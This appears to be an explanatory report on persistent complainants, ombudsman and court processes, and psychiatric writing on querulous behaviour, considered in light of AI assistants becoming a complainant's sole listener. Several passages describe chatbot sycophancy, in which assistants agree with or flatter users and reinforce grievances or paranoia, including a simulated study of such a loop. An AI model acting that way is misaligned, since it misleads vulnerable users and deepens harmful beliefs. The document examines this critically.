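# AI assistants and long-running complaints that institutions no longer answer

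## What it means for an assistant to be the only listener left

Most people who complain about a court, an insurer, an employer or a public agency give up or settle after a while. A small number carry on for years. Researchers call them unusually persistent complainants, people who pursue a complaint far longer and more intensively than others with similar complaints. *Vexatious Litigants and Unusually Persistent Complainants and Petitioners*, by the forensic psychiatrists Mullen and Lester (2006), reports estimates from Australian complaint agencies that this group made up a fraction of one per cent of complainants and took up 15 to 30% of the agencies' resources. Many of these complainants lose jobs, friends and partners along the way.

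By the time someone brings a long-running complaint to an AI assistant, a general-purpose conversational system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the institutions have usually stopped replying. The assistant can become the person's sole listener, the only one still responding after institutions, advisers and often friends have stopped. The person brings a grievance, which is a belief that they have suffered a wrong, together with a demand that someone put it right. The grievance may be sound or mistaken, and often it is partly both. The practical problem is how the assistant can help without dismissing a claim that may be true and without causing entrenchment, in which the person becomes more certain of the grievance, its scope widens and it does them more harm.

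### From complaint to closure

Suppose a government department stops a woman's benefit, and she believes it relied on the wrong records. She complains to the department. At this stage the department can still correct the record, restore the payment and apologise. If it refuses, she can ask for an internal review, in which the same department reconsiders its decision.

The next step is the ombudsman, an independent office that reviews complaints after the organisation concerned has had its chance to answer. In *Before you come to us*, Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman describes itself as the final stage for unresolved complaints. According to its *What we can and can't help with*, it can ask a body to admit mistakes, apologise, repay money the complainant has lost, improve its services, or look again at a decision it made badly. It cannot make the body dismiss anyone, pay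 compensation as a court would order it, or cancel a decision the body was entitled to make.

There can be a wide gap between recommending a remedy and ordering one, even when an ombudsman finds that the complainants are right. In March 2024 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman completed two investigations into how the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, had handled concerns about sexual exploitation and child abuse at two charities. The ombudsman's *High Court refuses Charity Commission judicial review challenge* reports that it found several failings and recommended an apology and financial redress for both complainants. The Commission sought judicial review, and the judge refused permission on 6 March 2026, two years after the findings. The ombudsman also laid special reports before Parliament, according to 1 Crown Office Row's *High Court refuses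 Charity Commission's judicial review in safeguarding dispute* (2026).

Many complaints never reach an investigation. According to a flowchart in the Queensland Ombudsman's *Casebook 2026* (2026), staff first ask whether the office covers the agency, then whether the agency has had a chance to fix the problem. They also require a good reason if the complaint is more than 12 months old. Next, they ask whether it looks like a problem with the agency's decision-making and whether an investigation would be likely to get an outcome. They gather evidence on whether the decision was wrong only after these checks. Australia's national office works in a similar way. In the July *Ombudsman Statement* (2026), Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson wrote that staff assess every complaint but do not formally investigate all of them, and that people sometimes say they expected more.

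The order of steps also matters and is easy to get wrong. A complaint must normally reach the British ombudsman within a year of the person learning of the problem, and a complaint about a government department has to go through a member of Parliament. The ombudsman generally cannot take a case that a court or tribunal could have dealt with, though the law leaves it some discretion. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Complaints* page, waiting for the ombudsman's answer does not extend the deadline for a tribunal review. Under the rules summarised in the Queensland Law Handbook, the state's ombudsman may refuse a complaint because the person has not used a right of appeal, or because the person has used it and further investigation would be unjustified. The woman with the stopped benefit could lose every route this way without anyone checking the records.

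A court hearing an appeal can decide who was right. When no appeal is available, the usual way to challenge a public body is judicial review. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that the judge examines how the body reached its decision and does not substitute a "correct" one. The court can declare the decision unlawful, quash it, or order the government to do or stop doing something, as the Institute for Government's *Judicial review* sets out. The department may then lawfully make the same decision again, so she could win her case and still have no benefit.

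At some point the institution closes the complaint, which means it decides to take no further action and often stops replying. Complaint systems exist mainly to repair and compensate, so for some people no stage of the process could have ended the matter. Lester, Wilson and colleagues (2004), in *Unusually persistent complainants*, found that the persistent group wanted compensation about as often as other complainants did, but far more often also wanted vindication (public recognition that they were right) and retribution (punishment of those they held responsible).

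### Four reasons for silence

A person whose letters go unanswered knows only that the replies have stopped. At least four different histories can produce that result.

The institution may have examined the claim and rejected it, as often happens. The Queensland Ombudsman closes about 85% of its investigations after confirming that the agency acted reasonably. That is a good reason for caution when an ombudsman has investigated a claim. The figure excludes complaints that staff turned away earlier, so it can't be used to judge them.

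The claim may have fallen outside the body's powers. Britain's Service Complaints Ombudsman, which covers the armed forces, wrote in *What the Ombudsman can and can't do* (2019) that people often ask why it did not investigate, award compensation or overturn a decision, and that the simple answer is usually "it's outside our powers". Australia's national ombudsman cannot investigate court decisions, government ministers or most employment disputes. A refusal on these grounds does not decide whether the claim has merit, though it may feel like a verdict.

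Someone may have mishandled the complaint. The NSW Ombudsman's *Managing unreasonable conduct by a complainant*, a manual for complaint staff in New South Wales, describes workplaces where staff avoid people they find difficult, pass their complaints to junior colleagues, or decline them "with little consideration of the merits". Lester and colleagues asked experienced ombudsman staff how the first recipient had dealt with each complaint. The staff judged the handling appropriate in only 53% of the persistent cases and 46% of the ordinary ones. These are second-hand judgements, and a badly handled complaint can still be unfounded. But with both figures near half, nobody should assume that a complaint was read properly just because the file is closed.

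An organisation may also have restricted contact because of how the person behaved. Ombudsmen use the term "unreasonable conduct by a complainant" for behaviour that puts unfair demands on staff or other complainants. The New South Wales Ombudsman's office renamed its manual so that the label would apply to the conduct and not the person. A limit on someone's emails is not evidence about the decision they were emailing about. Court orders are harder to interpret. A vexatious litigant is someone a court has barred from starting cases without permission because they repeatedly brought groundless ones. But Lester's *The querulant litigant* summarises the New South Wales statute as covering proceedings conducted to harass or cause delay, as well as those brought without reasonable ground. Such an order may therefore reflect the merits, the conduct or both, and you have to read the judgment to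 find out which.

One case can combine several of these histories. For example, a junior officer might brush off a complaint, the complainant might send forty emails, the department might limit contact, and the ombudsman might then reply that the one-year deadline has passed. The NSW Ombudsman describes people whose complaints shift from the original issue to allegations of collusion and corruption by the officers handling it, so that one dispute becomes several, each closed for its own reason. An assistant can't tell from silence alone which reason applies, but the last letter that gave reasons often shows it, if the person still has the letter and is willing to share it.

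### What the labels do and do not settle

Querulous behaviour is the persistent pursuit of a personal grievance in a way that seriously damages the person's own life and disrupts the institutions handling the complaint. It is not in itself a diagnosis. Lester places it at the far end of a spectrum. An ordinary complainant keeps their effort in some proportion to the loss and can accept a reasonable settlement. A difficult complainant is angry and feels victimised. A querulous person gives up one part of their life after another for the claim and is not satisfied by any offer.

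The psychiatrists Mullen and Lester consider someone who distrusts everybody but eventually takes the best deal on offer to be difficult rather than querulous. They also don't apply the term to social reformers who use complaints to advance a public cause, even disruptively, and would give them the benefit of any doubt.

A delusion is a false belief that resists evidence, while an overvalued idea is an understandable belief that has come to dominate a person's life. Mullen and Lester think querulous people are sometimes plainly deluded and sometimes somewhere between the two. Psychiatrists have not agreed on how to classify the condition. A systematic review, *Vexatious litigant vs paranoia querulans*, found 26 studies on the question: nine treated it as psychosis, five as neurosis, five as a disorder of behaviour, and seven as no psychiatric diagnosis at all. An assistant with a few pages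 of typed text is unlikely to do better, and the label would not show whether the department used the wrong records.

### How an assistant differs from a friend, a lawyer or a caseworker

Friends get tired of a complaint and change the subject, or say they have heard it before. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, point out that an assistant has no such limit and may go on exploring a worrying line of thought indefinitely. A friend's tiredness is useful because it can show the person how the complaint looks to others. Twenty years earlier, Mullen and Lester noticed that people who become querulous tend to lack, or to ignore, the common sense of those around them, and that helping them partly means replacing this "missing normalizing influence". Whether an assistant could replace it is one of the main questions about its role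 as the only listener left.

A friend who disagrees will probably still disagree a few days later. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Technological folie à deux* that a user dissatisfied with an assistant can give it new instructions or open a fresh conversation.

Lawyers cost money and can decline a weak case, which makes people stop and think. An assistant drafts a tenth letter as readily as the first, at almost no cost to the user. For someone conducting a court case without a lawyer, it may be the only drafting help available. The quality of that help is unclear. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) reports no empirical evidence on the quality of chatbots' legal advice, and notes that chatbots are not licensed to practise law. Longer letters don't necessarily help a complaint, either. In its *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare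 material for correspondence*, Ireland's Office of the Ombudsman accepts that these tools can help people organise their thoughts, but warns that the longer documents they produce often lack the information staff need and generally take longer to deal with, and it asks people to use their own words.

Unlike the friend or the assistant, the caseworker has access to the other side. Queensland's investigators can interview the officials who made a decision and inspect the records behind it. An assistant usually receives only one party's account. It can check that account for gaps and compare it with published rules, but it has no power to decide anything or to compel an agency to open a file.

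Some assistants keep notes from one session to the next, which can help or hurt the user. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI legal help, found 18 posts (11.8%) in which the system provided reminders, continuity and some steadiness, a role the study calls emotional infrastructure. One user facing eviction reported that ChatGPT had wrongly counted caregiver grants as income. In every later session, it also prompted the user to contact a law firm that works for free, where someone could catch the mistake.

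Stored context can also carry a mistaken belief forward. Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop in which a chatbot reinforces a user's belief, the user returns with the stronger belief, and that belief shapes the next reply. They ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a user and another playing the chatbot, and found that paranoia on either side increased it on the other. No human took part, and the researchers assigned the chatbot's personas, some of which were paranoia-reinforcing, so the simulations make the loop plausible but don't measure how often it happens to people.

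Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, would drive such a loop. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes the danger that users will mistake their own beliefs, repeated by the assistant, for outside confirmation. Someone whom everyone else has stopped answering may have no other confirmation. Most of this literature concerns delusions, though, and Augustin and colleagues say that their account still needs prospective testing. A dispute over a stopped benefit starts from something that did happen, so the findings may not fully apply.

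### Two errors, and the evidence on avoiding them

An assistant in this position can feed a mistaken grievance by agreeing too readily or simply by drafting whatever the user asks for, since the next appeal costs money and takes months even if the assistant never endorsed it. It can also dismiss a sound grievance by treating closure as proof that the claim failed, or by treating an agitated style as a symptom. Doctors have dismissed sound grievances even with far more information than an assistant has. Mullen and Lester cite a Finnish salesman committed for psychiatric treatment over allegations of tax fraud that later proved true.

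Both errors are harder to avoid because the same person often has both mistaken and sound grievances. Mullen and Lester write that the underlying grievance is almost always based on some actual injustice, even when the later claims have grown out of all proportion to it. An assistant could therefore commit both errors in a single reply, by agreeing that the ombudsman is part of a conspiracy while overlooking the incorrect record that started the dispute.

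No published controlled study appears to have tested assistants with this group. In 2004, Lester and colleagues called for controlled trials of better ways for complaint offices to manage such cases, which would have been the closest equivalent with human staff. The existing evidence is indirect, and each kind covers a different part of the problem.

Clinical cases show how a grievance can take over a life, but most of Mullen and Lester's patients came on court orders after threats or violence, so they represent the extreme. The 2004 comparison of 52 persistent complainants with 44 others shows how complaint staff thought the two groups differed. Histories of people who turned out to be right show the harm a wrong dismissal can do, but not how common wrong dismissals are. Ombudsmen's strategies are based more on their staff's regular experience with persistent complainants than on trials.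 Experiments on venting, belief change and sycophantic assistants can isolate causes, but few of their participants are years into a dispute. Court and complaint records, including those of Graciela Dela Torre, who used ChatGPT in a fight with a disability insurer, show consequences outside the laboratory but cover only people who filed something. Conversation logs come closest to the situation itself because they include the assistant's replies, but they are scarce. The largest analysis of delusional exchanges that Augustin and colleagues list covered 391,562 messages from 19 users.

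## Clinical case descriptions of people consumed by a grievance

The oldest evidence about people who cannot let a complaint go comes from psychiatrists' case histories, which go back to the mid-nineteenth century. A good case history follows one person through years of a dispute, which no experiment has done. But most of the patients came from hospitals or courts, and their lives had already fallen apart by the time anyone recorded their cases.

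### From Querulantenwahn to a disorder of behaviour

Courts treated persistent complaining as a nuisance before doctors treated it as an illness. Guillemard and Lévy (2023), in *La quérulence*, trace the first sanctions to a Prussian court regulation of 1793 against people who swamped the courts with plainly groundless complaints. In 1857 the forensic doctor Johann Ludwig Casper coined the medical term *Querulantenwahn*, roughly "litigants' delusion". Casper thought the sense of having rights was among the deepest human feelings. He described people who, after judges refused them again and again, spent their fortunes, studied the statutes day and night, and ended with a fixed belief that they were right and the whole world was wrong. He did not regard this as a separate illness, because in patients it blended with delusions of grandeur or persecution.

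His successors disagreed for decades about how to classify it. Richard von Krafft-Ebing considered it a kind of persecutory delusion, although he noticed that it started from real facts and that patients believed their enemies were after their rights rather than their lives. Emil Kraepelin separated it from paranoia in the 1909–1915 edition of his textbook and grouped it with reactions to experience, such as traumatic neurosis. He thought true paranoia was constitutional, whereas the litigant's delusion began with something that had really happened to the patient. If Kraepelin was right, what other people do after the original event may matter a good deal.

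By the 1890s many people in German-speaking countries thought psychiatrists were overusing the diagnosis, and in 1895 the psychiatrist Max Köppen proposed dropping the word from expert reports to avoid more scandals. According to Guillemard and Lévy, the Nazi regime used allegations of *Querulantenwahn* to justify arresting and deporting troublesome people, and the East German authorities later used the diagnosis too.

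The diagnosis of querulousness largely disappeared from clinical writing after about 1960. Caduff (1995), in *Compulsive Querulousness*, compared admissions to one Swiss clinic in 1922–1951 and 1964–1993 and found that doctors made the diagnosis less often in the later period. Caduff suggests that doctors may have avoided the word, even for patients who clearly fitted it, because of its negative associations. If so, the decline reflects doctors' habits more than the number of such people. The American diagnostic manual brought paranoia back in 1987 under the name delusional disorder, as *Seventy Years of Treating Delusional Disorder with Antipsychotics* recounts, but querulousness appeared there only as one possible feature of the persecutory type.

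Mullen and Lester point out that psychiatrists lost interest in the subject just as ombudsmen and complaint departments were multiplying. In their 2006 article, they tried to revive it by defining the disorder first by the behaviour and its consequences, and only secondarily by any abnormal state of mind behind it. A clinician can then recognise that a complaint is destroying someone's life without first settling whether the person is deluded. They also describe a spectrum of ways the disorder can begin, from a severe provocation at a bad time for someone with few vulnerabilities to a small stimulus that is enough on its own, sometimes because the person was already psychotic.

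The revival had critics. In 2008 a parliamentary committee in Victoria, Australia, held an inquiry into vexatious litigants, and both psychiatrists gave evidence. Martin Thomas of Melbourne's Mental Health Legal Centre told the committee that the diagnosis of querulous paranoia applied a medical model to a legal issue, and that people could misuse it to silence criticism. The committee declined to recommend any formal mechanism for referring such litigants to treatment.

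The psychiatrists Mullen and Lester describe three types of querulous behaviour. Unusually persistent complainants work mainly through ombudsmen and similar bodies. Vexatious litigants work mainly through the courts, often without a lawyer, because they have run out of money, worn out their lawyers' patience or trust nobody else to present the case. Petitioners write to politicians, heads of state and other prominent people, and their requests may gradually turn into demands, then recriminations, then threats. The types overlap, but Mullen and Lester's impression was that more of the petitioners had a severe and obvious psychosis, which had probably come before the complaining and was driving it.

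### The mortgage case

Their fullest example is a man in his late forties who complained to his local bank manager about how the bank had prepared his mortgage documents. The documents did contain irregularities, though they were minor and might have been expected to work in his favour. He was already short of money, and his marriage was in difficulty. The bank rejected the complaint, and about four years later he was making bomb threats.

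Mullen and Lester assess such cases by following changes in five domains. In the mortgage case they ran roughly like this:

| Domain | At the start | As the dispute grew | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims process | Complaint to the bank manager | Banking ombudsman, two regulators, a consumer organisation and repeated civil actions | Bomb threats to courts and banks, then prosecution |
| Grievance | Errors in documents and a possible loss | An actual loss, then major fraud and theft | A campaign of corruption threatening the nation's economy |
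| People held responsible | The bank's accountant | Bank managers, the ombudsman, lawyers and judges | His wife, the police, the prime minister and the secret services |
| State of mind | Rigid and discontented, but articulate and ambitious | Fixated on the grievance above everything else | Convinced of persecution and spying, and of his own destiny |
| Social situation | Small businessman, married, two children | Failing business, broken marriage, lost friends | Bankrupt, destitute and living alone |

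The man brought on part of the loss himself. He stopped paying the mortgage around the time he went to the ombudsman, the bank foreclosed, and the foreclosure led to more complaints and lawsuits. By then he had a real loss to complain about, much larger than anything in the original documents. He also had more people to blame. The ombudsman and the judges had nothing to do with the mortgage until he asked them for help, and he began to blame them too when they did not give him what he wanted.

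When the psychiatrists met him, he believed he was owed millions in punitive damages and that his victory would bring down the transnational corporation that owned his branch. He expected the public to recognise him as one of the major social reformers of his generation. Someone who met him only at this stage could easily have dismissed the mortgage error along with his claims about the secret services, even though the documents had been wrong. In the first month, a listener would have had little reason to expect any of what followed.

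Mullen and Lester call the case dramatic but typical in many respects. It is typical of the court-referred patients at their clinic, whom they call "a highly selected sample". All were men who were alone and destitute by the time they arrived. Caduff's patients, admitted to the Swiss clinic over six decades, were also mostly men, with medium or higher education and an experience of injustice as the trigger.

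Neither series can show how many people found a similar error, complained to an ombudsman, lost, and went back to work, because those people don't reach a forensic clinic. Mullen and Lester noticed personality traits in their patients such as rigidity, self-absorption and a feeling that nobody had recognised their abilities, but they say they saw these traits with hindsight. The same traits may be just as common among people who drop their complaints. So the mortgage case shows how a grievance can take over a life, but not how likely that is. An assistant that treated every persistent user as this man at an early stage would probably be wrong about most of them.

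### Delusion or overvalued idea

Querulous patients usually start from an actual injustice and give a detailed, apparently logical account of how one thing led to another, whereas many other deluded patients hold beliefs that grew out of an interpretation nobody else can follow. Querulous patients can also be likeable and infectiously enthusiastic. Some brought suitcases of papers to the clinic. The papers looked well ordered, but reading them revealed a mix of letters, legal decisions, international declarations on human rights and the patient's own educational certificates.

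For Mullen and Lester, the telltale sign is the gap between the original event and what the person now expects to come of it. That gap is a matter of degree, and clinicians draw the line between eccentricity and delusion in different places. Mullen and Lester list convictions that colleagues had accepted as merely eccentric: that one is owed millions for an act of trespass, that governments will fall over one's dental treatment, that the United Nations is keenly awaiting the result of a complaint about a local lawyer. They suspect that these colleagues confused how a belief arose with what it had become, and hesitated to call it a delusion because they could understand how it began.

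Some clinicians think a delusion can form late, in someone who was not psychotic when the dispute began. Over the years the person becomes more isolated and more certain that anyone who opposes them is acting out of malice. Only some come to believe that the persecution is organised. About a third of the patients believed that a conspiracy was spying on them.

Few of these patients accept treatment voluntarily at first, and a finding of delusion may decide whether doctors can compel it. Mullen and Lester worry that clinicians choose a vague label to avoid deciding whether a patient is deluded. The political history of the diagnosis is also a reason to worry that clinicians will find delusion where there is none. Mullen and Lester say that to judge properly, a clinician needs to take a careful history, read the documents dispassionately and make a real attempt to engage with the claims.

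Complaint letters are a poor guide to why someone writes them. *Glioblastoma and new-onset criminal behaviors in a geriatric patient*, a Swiss case report, describes an older man with no history of offending who in 2021 began threatening and defaming the psychiatrist who had assessed his fitness for work. He went on to write, often daily, to relatives, public figures and the authorities, alleging corruption and persecution. He had a brain tumour, but someone who saw only the letters might well have taken him for a lifelong quarreller.

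### Five distortions and the missing corrective

According to Mullen and Lester, querulous people look for confirmation, seize on whatever seems to support them and play down the rest. Plenty of people do that. What they add is a pedantic attention to selected details and a suspicion of anyone who questions their reading of them. The psychiatrists list five distortions in particular:

- Anyone who does not fully support the cause is an enemy.
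- If there is no progress, someone is maliciously interfering.
- Any compromise is a humiliating defeat.
- The grievance is the defining moment of the person's life.
- Being in the right means that the desired outcome must be both possible and necessary.

They consider the last one especially harmful when the person wants retribution and vindication, since complaint bodies and courts aren't set up to deliver either. The first is also harmful, because someone who sees a friend as an enemy for doubting one detail dismisses the doubt and loses a source of correction when they need it.

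Mullen and Lester describe two ways a person can lose the restraint of other people's common sense. Some people have hardly anyone around them, while others have family and friends but think themselves intellectually superior and discount what they hear. Isolation plausibly contributes to extreme beliefs, but case histories can't separate cause from effect. The man with the mortgage had few friends to begin with, and he lost them and his marriage because of the grievance.

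Company does not always help either. Mullen and Lester mention that querulous people sometimes gather small groups of like-minded supporters, which the internet has made easier. Guillemard and Lévy describe how sympathisers, real or imagined, can turn the shame of having been cheated into pride at belonging to a community of victims. That relieves the loneliness but may well harden the belief. Other people can act as a corrective only if they are willing to disagree sometimes and the person keeps listening when they do.

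### Two listeners who made things worse

Politicians and royal households receive many letters from petitioners, and their offices are skilled at spotting them. They usually reply with a bland, standard expression of interest and goodwill over the famous person's signature. Mullen and Lester found that recipients often treasured these replies as clear support for their cause. Mullen and Lester write that people who deal with querulous complainants get used to being shown form letters from ministers or members of the royal family as "the ultimate proof". Other recipients came to expect real help from the signatory, and their disappointment could set off a campaign of harassment.

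Nobody in those offices had endorsed anything. The harm came from letters that were warm but vague and carried an important name, so the reader could decide what they meant. An assistant's courteous opening, such as "your concerns are serious and deserve an answer", is similar. It commits the assistant to very little, but a user could copy it into the next submission as an independent finding. Nobody has shown that this has as much force as a letter from a palace, and it may not. A safer reply would state which point the assistant accepts and which it cannot judge.

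*Michael Kohlhaas Syndrome* (Ward, 2021) describes a second case, a 50-year-old Swiss woman who spent some weeks travelling around Britain. She told police that her family was working with the Swiss police, doctors and the mafia to kill her, and she was looking for legal help to have this investigated. She was in close contact with a woman in London who claimed she could provide legal aid for a fee. When the patient was admitted to hospital, staff concluded that this aid was reinforcing her persecutory delusions. They later learned that a Swiss hospital had already detained her and had diagnosed *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share, and Michael Kohlhaas syndrome. The syndrome is named after the horse dealer in Heinrich von Kleist's novella whose demand for justice ends in violence.

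Ward's account is a short conference abstract about a single patient. It doesn't say what the helper wrote or advised, or how staff reached their conclusion, and the patient's fear of murder is quite different from a dispute over a mortgage. The case is relevant because the helper offered practical assistance. Such assistance may support a belief even if nobody discusses whether it is true, since helping to prepare a legal case against imaginary murderers means treating them as a legal problem.

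This worry goes back at least to 1921, when *The Moral of Recent Experience*, an article in *The Hospital*, complained that litigious people were so plausible that they won sympathy from those who did not know them well. Now and then, it said, one of them enlisted a legal adviser and got into court. The article assumed that such grievances were imaginary, but Mullen and Lester's patients show that this is too simple.

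### What therapists advise, and how little they have tested

Mullen and Lester's first rule for therapy is to avoid arguing over who was right. If a therapist directly confronts the mistaken beliefs, the patient usually becomes intensely suspicious or justifies themselves at length, and either response tends to entrench the beliefs. Mullen and Lester talk instead about how the grievance is harming the patient and the family. With the man in the mortgage case, that would mean asking about his business, his children and how he was living, rather than about the loan documents.

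They do want the therapist to question the five distortions, gently and repeatedly, and to explain that courts and complaint bodies cannot provide the retribution and vindication the person wants, "however justified the cause". With that phrase, the therapist can be firm about what the system can do without judging the merits of the case.

The aim is to help the person find a way to stop without losing face. Mullen and Lester don't give an example, but one of the distortions they list is experiencing any compromise as humiliation, and a person who feels that way cannot simply accept an offer. Giving in completely may not work either. In *The Unreasonable, Querulant and Vexatious as Self Represented Litigants*, a set of slides for tribunal members, Lester warns that querulous people who are offered "total" reparation will extend their complaints. A way out might be a final written account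 of what happened, which the person can keep as a record and then stop adding to.

Clinicians from other traditions give partly similar advice. Guillemard and Lévy, writing from a psychoanalytic standpoint, warn the listener against becoming an "ideal saviour" and against contradicting the person. The listener can accept being a stable point of reference for someone in distress, as long as they don't believe they hold the solution. In Zurich, police and forensic specialists visit people whose conduct has alarmed officials. Guldimann, Brunner and Habermeyer (2021), in *Bedrohungsmanagement*, explain that the visitors first respond to what the person needs from a relationship, such as recognition, reliability or control over decisions. This builds goodwill, which helps the relationship withstand criticism. More than 80% of the people they approach agree to at least one conversation, and some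 remark that at last somebody is really listening. The figure comes from the service's internal statistics and measures willingness to talk, not whether anyone's grievance eased.

Staying silent on whether a claim has merit is the hardest part of this advice to apply to an assistant. A psychiatrist can avoid judging the claim because treatment is a separate job. If the person's only listener does the same, a valid claim may go unexamined and a deadline may pass. Martin Thomas argued to the Victorian inquiry that sitting down with difficult complainants, hearing their concerns and giving them good legal advice was often best for both their health and their dealings with the legal system. That seems a better starting point while a remedy might still exist. Mullen and Lester's approach makes more sense once competent people have examined the claim and only punishment is still in dispute.

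Evidence on treatment is mostly anecdotal. Older authors were pessimistic. One called treatment a thankless task, and another warned that therapy could ignite "bushfires of querulousness". In two follow-up studies that Mullen and Lester cite, most patients had received no specific therapy, and the few who took medication did not respond strongly. A 1993 report described successful treatment with the antipsychotic pimozide. Mullen and Lester themselves found fairly low doses of newer antipsychotics helpful, though obvious improvement often took months. They think cognitive therapy for delusions should help in theory.

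Some of their patients accepted treatment because a court had ordered it and they wanted to show that they obeyed the law. A number continued voluntarily after the order ended. They became less preoccupied and behaved differently, but none conceded having been wrong, and the core belief that they were right "never wavers". If that observation holds up, a listener can do some good without persuading the person that they were wrong, and success would mean that the person writes fewer letters and has a fuller life.

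The apparent benefit of drug treatment may not hold up, because nobody has tested it. Mullen and Lester knew of no treatment trial and of little beyond case reports. Without a comparison group, they could not separate the effect of the drug from the effects of time, the court order or regular contact with someone who took an interest. Fifteen years later, *Vexatious litigant vs paranoia querulans* screened 1,381 publications and included 56, one of which dealt mainly with management.

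### Violence and suicide

Courts sent Mullen and Lester most of their patients, so violence is bound to look common in their clinic. One man walked into an ombudsman's office with dynamite strapped to his body. They think serious violence may be uncommon outside the clinic, but in several serious or fatal attacks they knew of, the attacker had first made clear and specific threats. They advise people never to ignore a threat, and to call it a threat even when the person protests that they didn't mean it. Guldimann and colleagues stress that querulous behaviour is not automatically linked to violence, and that officials must always ask whether they are simply dealing with a critical citizen.

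Persistence may be a more useful warning sign than urgency. *Threats to public figures and association with approach*, a 2022 study, used physical approach as a stand-in for violence. Among people with a grievance, those who had kept up their intrusions for longer and used more ways of communicating were more likely to approach, as were those with a mental disorder. Among people who had made threats, deadlines and signs of recent escalation did not predict an approach. The subjects were already fixated on a public figure, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has spent three years writing to an insurer.

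Guillemard and Lévy believe that people at the end of a querulous course are more often suicidal than murderous, although they have no figures for this. *From Querulous to Suicidal* (Lévy, Prudent and colleagues, 2017) reports on interviews with 18 people in long-running litigation. Four spoke of suicidal thoughts, and none had attempted suicide. One, whom the researchers call M. Maubert, had lost more than 30,000 euros to a swindler and had tried several times to get justice. He had come to see himself as a burden and said that his death would benefit his children. The researchers thought that perhaps only one of the 18 was a genuine querulous litigant, so an assistant should not expect this risk only in users who fit the clinical picture.

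Lévy and colleagues also collected eight press reports of public suicide attempts between 2008 and 2017, several of them by people whose claims or appeals had failed. They chose cases in which the reasons were known, and they had no psychiatric histories for the people involved, so the reports can't show how often a refusal leads to an attempt. From the interviews and press reports, they infer that the danger grows when the person loses hope of redress, particularly when nobody answers. If they are right, an AI assistant should ask a user who has just received a final refusal how they are and whether they are safe before starting on the next letter.

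Clinicians disagree about whether to encourage hope. Lévy and colleagues suggest that officials and professionals might prevent some of these acts by listening openly and supporting the person's hope of compensation. Mullen and Lester want people to be told early and plainly what they cannot have. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Mullen and Lester's warning concerns retribution and vindication, and a person who cannot get those may still be able to get compensation or a corrected record. Encouraging hope when no remedy remains is harder to defend, since it could lead to another year of appeals and a worse disappointment.

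## A controlled comparison of persistent and ordinary complainants

In a 2004 study, Lester and colleagues compared people who complain for years with people who made a similar complaint and then stopped, to find out how the two groups differ, which case histories can't show. Complaint bodies still rely on the study. Wheeler, in *Responding to unreasonably persistent litigants*, an article for judges, calls it the most significant and most often cited Australian research on querulous behaviour.

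Experienced staff at six Australian ombudsman offices went through inactive cases and picked out the people they regarded as unusually persistent. For each one they chose a control, the next closed case on the register with a complainant of the same sex and roughly the same age and a broadly similar complaint. They then filled in a questionnaire about each person. The researchers sent out 110 questionnaires and got 96 valid ones back, covering 52 persistent complainants and 44 controls. Men made up 72% of the persistent group but slightly under half of the offices' clients.

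No complainant took part. The staff chose the cases themselves, so they knew which group each person belonged to. The researchers drew the questions partly from the old psychiatric literature on querulous people. Both choices probably exaggerated the contrast between the groups.

### How the two groups differed

| | Persistent (52) | Ordinary (44) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time with the complaint bodies | 35 months | 8.3 months |
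| Complaint resolved when the case closed | 23% | 87% |
| Wanted compensation | 61% | 58% |
| Wanted better services | 42% | 47% |
| Wanted acknowledgement of mistreatment and an apology | 67% | 32% |
| Wanted public recognition of their struggle | 25% | 0% |
| Wanted retribution, usually a dismissal or prosecution | 43% | 11% |
| Sent more than ten letters | 60% | 9% |
| Misused legal terms | 42% | 2% |
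| Used three or more kinds of emphasis, such as capitals and underlining | 57% | 11% |
| Threatened staff by phone or in person | 52% | 0% |
| Damaged close relationships by pursuing the complaint | 31% | 2% |
| Seriously damaged their own finances by pursuing it | 29% | 7% |

The first two rows mean little, since staff chose the persistent group for complaining for so long. The aims are more informative. The persistent group were more likely to seek vindication and retribution, and also to demand justice as a matter of principle (60% against 18%). In addition, 31% of them changed the nature or grounds of their complaint, while none of the controls did.

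Roughly seven in ten people in each group said they had lost money. Staff believed this of 59% of the controls but only 39% of the persistent complainants, although the confidence interval for that comparison just includes no difference. They thought 31% of the persistent group had suffered no substantial loss, against 9% of controls. Staff felt some rapport or sympathy with only 12% of the persistent complainants, against 86% of controls, but still thought about two thirds of the persistent group had suffered a substantial loss.

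Staff admitted trying to avoid contact with 48% of the persistent complainants and none of the controls, and they had reasons for this. Among the persistent complainants, 17% made direct threats in writing, 32% made veiled ones, and 16% threatened to kill themselves if the complaint was not settled to their satisfaction. No control did any of these things. So when someone tells an AI assistant that officials are avoiding them, they may well be right, and the avoidance may have started after the officials became frightened.

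Staff found 95.5% of the persistent group's written complaints too long and hard to follow, compared with 17% of the controls', and parts of the letters were unintelligible in 42% of persistent cases. The style and volume of the writing accounted for 31% of the variation in persistence according to the results section, or "over a third" according to the discussion section. Either way, most of the variation remains unexplained. Volume is also partly a measure of persistence itself, because someone who complains for three years sends more letters.

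### Why initial handling did not separate the groups

Lester and colleagues did not find that a clumsy first response had turned people into persistent complainants. They had hoped to, because agencies could then do something about it. Staff thought that 53% of persistent cases and 46% of ordinary ones had been handled well at first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unreasonable delay was about as common in both groups (25% and 30%), and so were blanket denials (23% and 18%).

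More than half of the ordinary complainants had therefore experienced poor handling, and most of them still reached a resolution. A bad first response is evidently not enough to cause years of complaining. The findings still reflect badly on the agencies, because by the staff's own count, nearly half of the persistent complainants had good reason to object to how their complaint was treated, whether or not the original complaint was sound.

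The study also leaves open whether early handling makes a difference. Everyone in it had already taken a failed complaint to an ombudsman, so it excluded people who got a decent answer the first time. If poor handling sends many people to an ombudsman, it would be common in both groups, and comparing them would hide its effect.

The sample was also small. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives the seven-point gap a margin of error of about 20 points, so persistent complainants may have received good handling anywhere from 13 points less often to 27 points more often than the others. Staff reported overt hostility from the first agency in 8% of persistent cases and 2% of ordinary ones, or about four people compared with one. A real difference of that size could easily fail a significance test in a sample this small.

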